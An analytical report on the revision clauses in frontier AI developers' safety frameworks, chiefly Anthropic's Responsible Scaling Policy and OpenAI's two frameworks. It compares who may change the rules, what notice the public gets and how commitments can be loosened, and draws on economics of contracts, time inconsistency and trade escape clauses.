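# Revision clauses in AI safety frameworks: when they let a developer learn and when they let it escape its commitments

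## What is a revision clause in an AI safety framework?

An AI safety framework is a document setting out how a developer of advanced AI models will identify, assess and limit the severe risks those models could pose. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write such documents. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires the largest developers to publish one.

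A revision clause is the part of a framework that covers when and why the developer may change the framework, who decides, and how outsiders find out. All twelve documents that METR compared contain one, even if it is only a sentence long.

### How a framework works

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines AI safety frameworks as risk management policies meant to keep the risks of the most capable AI systems at an acceptable level. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI. It sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which it calls somewhat arbitrary. No universal standard sets the acceptable level of risk, so each developer chooses its own and thereby decides how demanding its commitments are.

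Most frameworks turn this into four steps, as in OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons, which METR quoted in December 2025. The first step is to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for action once a model reaches it. OpenAI's "High" threshold in this area was a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so the second step is a test. OpenAI's evaluators used a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, along with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The third step is a safeguard. If the model reached the threshold, OpenAI had to put protections in place that were strong enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The fourth step is what happens if the safeguard is not ready, which in this case was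 that OpenAI could not release the model. At a still more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A conditional commitment requires little of a developer until its condition is met, when the developer must act or break the commitment. OpenAI reached that point in 2026. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also pausing certain frontier training, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks after Constantin's report, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic has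 paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Not every framework has all four links. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. The first RSP had the strict form. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it declines to follow unilaterally.

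### The parts of a revision clause

A full revision clause specifies six things: what triggers a review or change, the scope of the framework open to change, who may propose a change, who must approve it, what notice outsiders get before new text takes effect, and what record the developer keeps of its changes. The record can be a changelog, which lists what changed and why, or a redline, which shows every altered word against the previous version.

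Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers most of this in three sentences. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. In the clause METR quoted from the South Korean company Naver's framework, by contrast, Naver promised only to keep the framework up to date and did not specify an approver, notice or record.

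A developer can use a revision clause to change the clause itself. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to publish new text before any change took effect, but version 3.4 allows publication on the same day. The difference is small and may only be tidier drafting, but it means a developer can revise the notice period too.

A revision clause can schedule reviews at fixed intervals. OpenAI's called for a review at least once a year, and Microsoft's for an explicit discussion every six months. A clause can also require a review when a specified event happens. Google DeepMind promised an earlier update if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its framework, or its adherence to the framework, had been "materially undermined". The start-up Magic had a much more specific trigger. Once its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark, it had to add a full system of dangerous-capability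 tests to its policy before substantial further development.

The remaining kind is the developer's own discretion, usually implied by the phrase "living document", which both OpenAI and Anthropic have used. A schedule or a specified event obliges the developer to review the framework, whereas this phrase only allows the company to change the text at any time, for any reason it finds good enough. The company keeps that power even if the clause also sets a schedule, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's current clause sets no review interval, and the company published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

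### Five things that can happen to one rule

Revising a rule is easy to confuse with other ways of dealing with it. Suppose a developer's framework includes this rule: "We will test every released model for dangerous capabilities every three months." The developer finished its last tests on 1 March, so the next are due by 1 June.

| What the developer does | In the example | The written rule afterwards |
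|---|---|---|
| Revises the rule | On 15 May the board changes "three months" to "six months". | Different, for every model |
| Interprets the rule | The safety officer decides that "every three months" means once in each calendar quarter. | Same words, narrower or wider meaning |
| Grants an exception | The chief executive lets one model skip the June tests because the company will withdraw it in July. | Unchanged, and in force for all other models |
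| Misses the deadline (a breach) | The tests finish on 4 June, three days late. | Unchanged, and broken |
| Replaces the test | On 1 June the team runs a new set of biology tasks in place of the old set. | Unchanged, though a pass now means something else |

The change from three months to six is a loosening because the new text requires less than the old text in the same circumstances. A change to two months would be a tightening. Neither term implies that the change was wise or unwise.

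An interpretation can change what a commitment requires as much as a revision can. Under the calendar-quarter reading, the developer could test on 2 January and again on 29 June, 178 days later, and still comply. The public text would not change, and the changelog would have no entry. Developers may also give the powers to revise and interpret to different people. At Anthropic, a revision needs the board's approval, while the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the passage granting that power does not require those calls to be published.

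A developer that writes a standing exception into a rule seldom needs to revise the rule. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quoted it, recommended a level of security for the most dangerous models but also accepted a model if the company "otherwise" judged its security adequate, for instance because it matched the protection of comparable models.

A breach damages the rule less than the other outcomes do, because everyone can still see what the developer promised and measure how far it fell short. A developer can sometimes avoid a breach by revising the rule first. If the invented developer realises in mid-May that it cannot finish its tests by 1 June, it can miss the date and admit it, or its board can lengthen the interval before the deadline, so that finishing the same tests on 4 June breaks no rule.

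Replacing a test is the hardest of the five to classify. A threshold describes what a model can do, and a test checks whether it can, so a better test makes the rule work better. But a test on which models score lower will also keep them under the threshold, even if its wording stays the same. Whether replacing a test counts as a revision depends on whether the framework specifies the test. The first RSP specified some, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a general requirement to show that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Since then it has been able to change tests without revising the policy.

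Four of the five appear together in one episode. Anthropic's log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 account of its first year under the policy. The company had breached the policy by finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without changing the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required. The new version resolved that ambiguity, clarified how to count the interval, and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had improved the evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, and the company disclosed the lapse voluntarily. But it also missed a deadline and then gave itself a later one, and the only published judgement that the lapse posed minimal risk is its own.

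### One clause, two uses

A typical revision clause lets a developer either tighten or loosen its framework. Microsoft's clause, as quoted by METR, was unusually explicit that advances in the science could add requirements or "remove the need for existing requirements". Anthropic made changes in both directions within seven weeks in the spring of 2025. On 31 March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger its thresholds had not covered separately. On 14 May it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats in question did not require this protection.

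A developer's power to revise its framework has sometimes been less visible than the commitments in it. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, written in a personal capacity on the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), concedes that readers could easily think the RSP bound the company irrevocably. In fact, Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

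Meta went further and made revision part of the assessment procedure. Under its framework, as METR quoted it, if a model appeared to uniquely enable a catastrophic threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and repeat the assessment to decide which threshold the model belonged under. This could be good science, since the first description of a threat is often too crude and development stays paused during the check. It could equally let a company change its criteria while deciding whether a model meets them, and the written procedure doesn't distinguish between these uses.

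This makes a framework hard to judge from outside. Alaga and colleagues treat revision as a mark of robustness, meaning that a framework allows for uncertainty about the risks and about its own methods. One of their questions for graders is whether the developer continually reviews the framework and updates it "where appropriate". They want updates to bring in new scientific findings and lessons from experience. That is surely right for AI, because many of the risks are poorly understood and a framework that nobody could change would never correct its omissions. But a company that dropped one inconvenient duty every year would also be reviewing and updating continually, and the words "where appropriate" leave graders to decide whether such changes count. Graders can't rely on the presence of a revision clause either, because all twelve frameworks have one. It remains an open question what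 else an outsider could examine, in the clause or in how a developer uses it, to tell whether a change adds a missing risk or removes a duty that was about to constrain the developer.

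## What must a developer do today before it changes its framework?

Anthropic needs a board vote to change its framework. It must also consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and publish the new text by the day the change takes effect. OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote one to satisfy regulators, and must show any material changes in it to a board committee and a subsidiary's board, then publish its reasons within 30 days. The other, the Preparedness Framework, contains OpenAI's strictest commitments. An internal safety group makes recommendations about changes to it, and the company's leadership decides. Neither company needs an outsider's consent, and both can relax some of their safeguards without amending their frameworks.

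### Anthropic's clause, step by step

The latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. On a plain reading, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change together, and the board can approve it even if the trustees object.

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic gave the trustees a veto. It needs their approval to choose an external reviewer for a Risk Report, its periodic public account of model risks. It also needs their approval for the report itself if a decision to proceed rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. The trustees cannot veto a change to the policy itself, but their objection would still carry weight because they elect most of the board.

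The difference between consultation and approval matters most for definitions. Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The same term appears in two of Anthropic's promises to delay its models, both of which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, explaining that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is plausible, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. But the board can redefine it without the trustees' approval, and so change when Anthropic must get an external review and when it must delay a model.

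Anthropic can complete the whole procedure in less than a week and still comply with the clause. Suppose tests on a Monday suggest that a model will cross a threshold within weeks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a higher threshold on Tuesday, the board could consult the trustees and vote on Thursday, and Anthropic could publish the new policy on Friday with immediate effect.

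### What the clause leaves out

Version 3.4 sets no review interval and names no event that forces a review. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates "as needed". Earlier versions required a little more. According to GovAI, versions 1.0 through 2.2 included a procedural commitment to update the policy regularly. Version 2.1 added a commitment that Anthropic would reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of required safeguards.

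Anthropic's policy does schedule other kinds of review. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, and Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation. Neither review has to consider whether the rules themselves are good. The weakness is that Anthropic revises the parts it happens to be worried about and has no set date by which it must review the parts it has neglected. Too little revision doesn't seem to be the immediate problem, given how often Anthropic has amended the policy in 2026.

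The clause also has no waiting period. Even a two-week wait after publication would let employees, researchers and journalists object before a change took effect. A delay would also hold up urgent new safeguards, which is a good reason not to delay every change, but a weaker reason not to delay changes that relax a requirement.

Under Anthropic's clause, the same people follow the same steps whether they are adding a threshold or deleting one. Another passage in the policy comes close to a rule against loosening. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or replace them with equally strong or stronger ones. The board could remove that promise through the ordinary procedure, but it would have to do so in public.

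The clause requires Anthropic to record what changed, but not to explain why. In practice the changelog usually gives reasons, though some are much more detailed than others. The May 2025 entry on insider threats includes a long justification. The May 2026 entry justifies a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in half a sentence, on the grounds that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". For the complete rewrite of February 2026, the changelog only links to an explanation published elsewhere.

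Anthropic doesn't have to publish a redline either, though it often does. As of May 2026, its version list offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The omission for 3.0 is understandable, because that version was a complete rewrite and a redline would have marked most of the text as changed. Still, it left readers with the most work for the largest change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, added a useful second record by devoting a section to changes in the policy since the previous report, though the policy does not require such a section.

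### What Anthropic can change without amending the policy

Since February 2026, much of what Anthropic plans to do has been in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It sets dated goals for security, alignment and safeguards, which the company describes as public goals, not hard commitments. The RSP requires Anthropic to have a Roadmap but doesn't specify who must approve changes to it, so Anthropic can change a goal without the board vote it needs to edit the RSP.

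Unlike the RSP, the Roadmap has a rule about the direction of changes. Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach it. The promise is soft, and Anthropic judges its own motives, but the rule at least covers the kind of change that should raise suspicion. Anthropic must also keep old Roadmaps online and discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports.

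The resulting record can be quite good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting around its chemical and biological safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to match the combined results of all the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic graded itself, but readers can still compare the result with the original promise and its date.

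Day-to-day safeguards are easier to change. Anthropic must either follow the protections described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so the public might not learn that a safeguard was weakened until months later. The company promises "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this promise does not cover temporary changes.

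### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI does not appear to have published its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, so the latest text is still version 2, from April 2025. Constantin reported that OpenAI said it was planning the rewrite because most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group considers whether new research justifies recommending changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI reviews the list of dangers it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information". It also expected, but did not commit, to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. That forecast seems to have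 been wrong, because the announcement designating Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model still linked to the April 2025 framework.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to meet the requirements of California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its more detailed revision clause requires OpenAI to assess the framework at least every 12 months. The company's lawyers also take account of new laws, new model capabilities, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Any of seven listed officers and groups, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose a change. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required.

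It is less clear who approves the result, because OpenAI's "Update and approval process" section names no approver. OpenAI presents material updates to its foundation's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which could mean a vote or a briefing. The company has 30 days from the update to publish what changed and why. If a material update took effect on 1 March, OpenAI could release a model under the new rules on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. Anthropic would have had to publish the new text by 1 March, but its clause would not have required any reasons. OpenAI's duty to publish also covers only "material" updates, and its framework does not define the term.

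The top tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has almost exactly the same definition as the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the regulatory document, bars deployment when the remaining risk is too high but has no equivalent requirement to halt. OpenAI could therefore remove the halt from the Preparedness Framework without changing the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, which are the practices a company is freest to drop.

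### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI can also require less of itself without amending the Preparedness Framework. The provision applies when another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability, in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets these conditions:

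1. It rigorously confirms that the situation has actually occurred.
2. It assesses that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back up that claim.

When OpenAI published the provision in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the sentence announcing that the company "may adjust" its requirements. The announcement was slightly narrower than the framework, because it referred to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework can allow an adjustment when a rival only develops one.

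These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and the third is especially valuable because an outsider can check whether OpenAI made an announcement. But the second and fourth get easier to satisfy as the rival gets more careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 out of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50. OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the extra risk is small, since anyone its own filters stopped could already go to the rival. If the rival's filters stopped only 10 attempts, both arguments would be stronger and OpenAI could drop below 60.

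If a dangerous capability is already freely available, strict filters on a second model prevent less harm and still block legitimate biologists, which is a serious argument for this provision. But the argument assumes that attackers can switch models easily and that the rival's weakness will last. The rival might fix its filters a month later, and the provision doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own. OpenAI also does the confirming and assessing itself, and sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement. If several developers adopted the same provision, one careless company could lower the minimum safeguards for all of them.

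The framework also contains a less conspicuous way to reduce safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on any new model are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. That passage does not require public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not write that a reduction prompted by a rival must go through the stricter provision, though a charitable reader would assume so. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient without using that provision.

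OpenAI's full requirements apply unless it can confirm that a rival has fallen short. Anthropic, by contrast, treats the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay its own models to meet a comparable standard in only two circumstances. The first is when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic must then delay its own models until it matches them.

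Uncertainty about competitors therefore has opposite effects on OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are, its own requirements stay in place, whereas the same uncertainty keeps Anthropic's promise to delay from taking effect. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information it needs. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is a statement of intent. In Anthropic's favour, it sets a higher bar for relying heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead than for amending the policy. The board and the trustees must both approve, and the company must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

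### How the procedures compare

| Document | When a review falls due | Who proposes and who decides | What the public gets | Rule for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No set date or event | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves in consultation with the Trust | The new text by the day it takes effect, and a list of differences | No general rule |
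| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | When Anthropic achieves a goal, it sets new ones | No named proposer or approver | Progress updates and past versions | Anthropic tries not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | At least once a year | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | A list of key changes, in version 2 | Four conditions when the reason is a rival's weaker safeguards |
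| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months, and after developments such as new laws or incidents | Seven officers and groups can propose; no named approver | Changes and reasons within 30 days, if the update is material | No general rule |

Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to review their frameworks as often as Microsoft, which holds discussions every six months. They also don't have Meta's rule that development stays paused while the company revises its assessment of a dangerous model. Both can rewrite a threshold while they are still testing the model that might cross it.

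Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what they must tell the public about an ordinary change. Anthropic must publish the change promptly but doesn't have to give its reasons. OpenAI's regulatory framework requires it to explain the change, and allows it a month to do so. Neither company promises to publish both the text and the reasons before a change takes effect, and a critic would need both by then to stop a bad change.

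## Why can the same clause serve both learning and escape?

A developer writes its safety framework before it knows what its future models will be able to do, so some of the rules will turn out to be wrong. By the time a rule binds, the developer also knows what it would have to give up to follow the rule. A revision clause lets the developer change the rule for either reason. Economists have good arguments both for and against granting that power.

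### Rules written before the facts

Hart (2017) says in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that all real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't cover everything that might happen. His example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the mine finds it cheaper to dig coal with a high ash content, which costs the plant more to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Hart asks who has the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract left open.

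Safety frameworks leave many questions open. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" will eventually have to cover models and attackers that its drafters did not foresee. The developer then decides what the rule should have been, even though the rule exists to restrain the developer.

Moving the right to someone else has a drawback too. If the plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs permission to try out improvements and may lose part of the gain, so she has less reason to think of any. Similarly, safety staff might propose fewer improvements to tests if each one needed an outsider's consent. Some contracts deal with this by moving control when circumstances change. Hart cites a study of venture capital deals by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that investors often gained control if a start-up's earnings fell below a stated level, without anyone having to show that the founder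 had misbehaved. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses, the same people control revisions no matter how close a model is to a threshold.

Regulators have the same problem with old rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that dealt with it well. To count as "planned adaptation", a programme needed a prior commitment to re-examine a rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Only five of 32 federal initiatives qualified. Over half failed an earlier check on whether the initiative had actually happened and had substantively changed rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that agencies had kept any of them. A few other initiatives changed rules without a concerted attempt to learn what the rules had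 done, which they call "changing without learning".

The best of the five was the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for air pollution. Congress required the agency to review its health standards every five years. The early standard for airborne particles covered all sizes together, because the worry was visible black smoke. Studies later tied the harm mostly to smaller particles, so the agency narrowed the standard to those under 10 micrometres and then added a limit for those under 2.5. Without revision, the standard would have kept measuring the wrong thing, as a capability threshold easily could. The agency relaxed some air standards after review and tightened others, so a loosening does not by itself show that a review has failed.

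The agency missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. It's much less clear who could force a developer to carry out a review it had promised in a voluntary framework.

All five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from the people who changed the rule. In air safety, Congress made the crash investigators independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics had accused officials of resisting the investigators' recommendations. AI developers mostly do both jobs themselves. Even at OpenAI, which separates its advisory group from its leadership, both are inside the company.

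McCray and colleagues add that keeping a rule open to revision is useful even if the rule turns out to be right. If everyone regards a rule as permanent, researchers and their funders have little reason to find out whether it works, but a coming review gives them a reason to study it.

Those who depend on a rule may still want it to stay the same. Morgan (2014) describes a proposal he made for the government to revise its carbon capture and storage standards every eight years, as needed. An industry group was alarmed and asked for certainty. It accepted the proposal once it understood that revisions wouldn't affect existing operating licences unless they involved a major risk. With AI frameworks the positions are reversed, since the company writes the rule and the public wants to know that it won't change halfway through a project.

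### Promises that are best to make and not best to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the classic argument against discretion. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere and the government would never need the levees. But people can see that once the houses are up, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build, and the government builds the levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out when the time comes.

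The two-period version shows exactly what goes wrong. The government chooses a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂, citizens respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already in the past, and the government picks the π₂ that does most good from there. The best plan made at the start would also have counted this term, where X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which citizens respond:

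(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much the expected later policy changes what people do early on, and the bracket is the value of that change. A government that decides afresh each time leaves this term out, and does worse as a result unless one of the factors is zero, for instance because nobody paid attention to the promise.

In a safety framework, π₂ is what the developer does when a model reaches a threshold, and x₁ is what other people do beforehand because they expect the developer to keep its word. An engineer might take a job with the developer, a legislator might put off a law, and a rival might adopt similar rules. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the others have already acted, so a developer that considers only what is best from then on will give their actions no weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy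 v3*, asks whether Anthropic benefited from people relying on promises it later dropped. If people expect a revision, they discount the promise from the start, and the developer loses the benefit of making it even if it would have kept it.

A developer could sincerely want to prevent catastrophes and still persuade itself to skip every pause when it came due. Kydland and Prescott argue against giving policymakers discretion without assuming that they are "stupid or evil". The government in their model shares its citizens' goals and takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where no conflict of interest could explain it.

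The flood-plain story leaves out reputation. A developer will make more promises later, so it has a reason to keep this one. The strength of that reason depends on how much the developer values future trust compared with releasing a model this month. Competition makes the release seem more urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first.

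*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the most pessimistic case. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (flat out), while safety research advances at a fixed rate between the two. If the firms start tied and certain conditions hold, including one on how heavily they discount the future, the only credible outcome is that both race for ever. An outcome is credible if each firm's plan is still its best choice at every later moment. A promise to slow down fails this test because the firm would want to abandon it when the time came. The result depends on the model's conditions, and real developers do sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic has.

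A developer may also be unable to predict how tempted it will be to escape its commitments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind took more risks. A company that writes its framework while in the lead may therefore make commitments that it will be more tempted to escape if it falls behind. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial game.

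Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested a two-year delay before new rules take effect. That would be far too long for AI, since a mistaken threshold would stay in place for several generations of models. Their advice also works best when somebody already knows which rule is good, and developers often don't.

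### Leaving a rule at a price

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or significantly costly. By that definition, a framework that its developer can rewrite at no cost isn't a commitment, but one that can be rewritten only at some cost may be. Trade economists have studied how large the cost should be.

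Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a promise for a while, for example to protect an industry that imports are ruining. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain that governments want such clauses because they can't foresee, when they sign, how hard their own industries will later push for protection. Without an escape clause, one bad year could wreck the whole agreement, but if using the clause carried no penalty, governments would use it all the time.

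In Rosendorff and Milner's model, each government compares what it would gain by breaking the rule this year, the price of the escape clause, and the most it would pay to stay in the agreement. Suppose the clause costs 5 and a government would pay at most 20 to stay. If breaking the rule would gain it 3, it keeps the rule. If the gain is 12, it pays the 5, protects its industry for a time and then returns to the rule. But if the clause costs 25 and the gain is 30, it leaves the agreement permanently. The right price is high enough to deter governments from using the clause for small gains, but low enough that they would rather pay than leave. That price falls if governments care less about the future. No outside body has to enforce the payment, but someone has to verify that it was made.

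Requiring a party to give something up when it uses an escape clause helps because outsiders can't see its true reason for escaping. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it is under. The requirement separates these governments by how much pressure they face, since one under light pressure won't give anything up. For a safety framework, though, how badly a developer wants to drop a rule is the wrong thing to sort by, because it might want to do so either because the rule is mistaken or because a very profitable model is about to break it. The developer with the profitable model may well be more willing to give something up.

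Governments moved away from relying on compensation to limit the use of escape clauses. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that they invoked the main escape clause of the postwar trade regime 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while compensation to trading partners dwindled until it hardly mattered. Instead, a government had to prove that it faced specified circumstances, and other governments could challenge its claim, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002. Requiring proof is closer to what a revision clause needs, because it tests the reason for departing from a commitment.

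Helfer's evidence from human rights treaties is less encouraging. Many of these treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Stable democracies with strong courts tend to state which rights they are suspending and for how long. Governments that face weak courts and little risk of losing elections tend to give no such information and to renew the suspension year after year. Governments used the same clause differently depending on whether anyone at home could hold them to account.

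AI developers face little formal accountability of this kind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Public criticism was a possible penalty, but nobody set how severe it would be or checked that it was severe enough. A revised framework also stays revised until somebody changes it again, whereas a trade escape expires and the original rule applies again.

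Making formal revision harder might push developers towards easier ways out of their commitments. Rosendorff and Milner describe how governments used complaints about unfairly cheap imports as a "poor man's" escape clause, because these complaints didn't require the compensation that the formal clause did. Similarly, a developer that found it hard to amend a threshold could reinterpret it or replace the test instead.

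### A small model of the trade-off

The two arguments support opposite conclusions, and some invented numbers help illustrate when each one is stronger. The numbers are not estimates for any real company.

Suppose a rule has a 40% chance of being wrong, and correcting a wrong rule benefits the public by 10 units. If the rule is right, the developer still drops it half the time, which harms the public by 30 units. Compared with never revising, unrestricted revision gains the public an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 units from good changes and loses it 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 from bad ones, a net loss of 5. The public would be better off if nobody could change the rule, even though it may be wrong.

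Adding a reviewer who approves 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones reduces the gain to 3.2 and the loss to 1.8. The power to revise, which was harmful without the reviewer, now has a net value of +1.4, even though the reviewer gets one in five decisions wrong.

| Assumptions | Free revision | Revision with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −5 | +1.4 |
| The developer drops a sound rule 1 time in 10 | +2.2 | +2.8 |
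| The developer drops a sound rule 1 time in 50 | +3.6 | +3.1 |
| The rule has a 90% chance of being wrong | +7.5 | +6.9 |
| Dropping a sound rule costs 100 | −26 | −2.8 |
| Dropping a sound rule costs 100, and fixing a wrong one gains 100 | +10 | +26 |

Free revision works better than a fixed rule if the developer drops sound rules less than about 22% of the time. It works better than having a reviewer only if that rate is below about 6%, because the reviewer then does more harm by blocking good changes than it prevents by stopping the few bad ones. Free revision also works best when the rule is almost certainly wrong, which may well be true of a first threshold for a danger nobody has yet measured.

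Strict review doesn't help much if it blocks good and bad changes equally. Rejecting half of each only halves the loss, to −2.5. With the original numbers, revision is worth having only if the reviewer approves good changes at more than 2.25 times the rate of bad ones.

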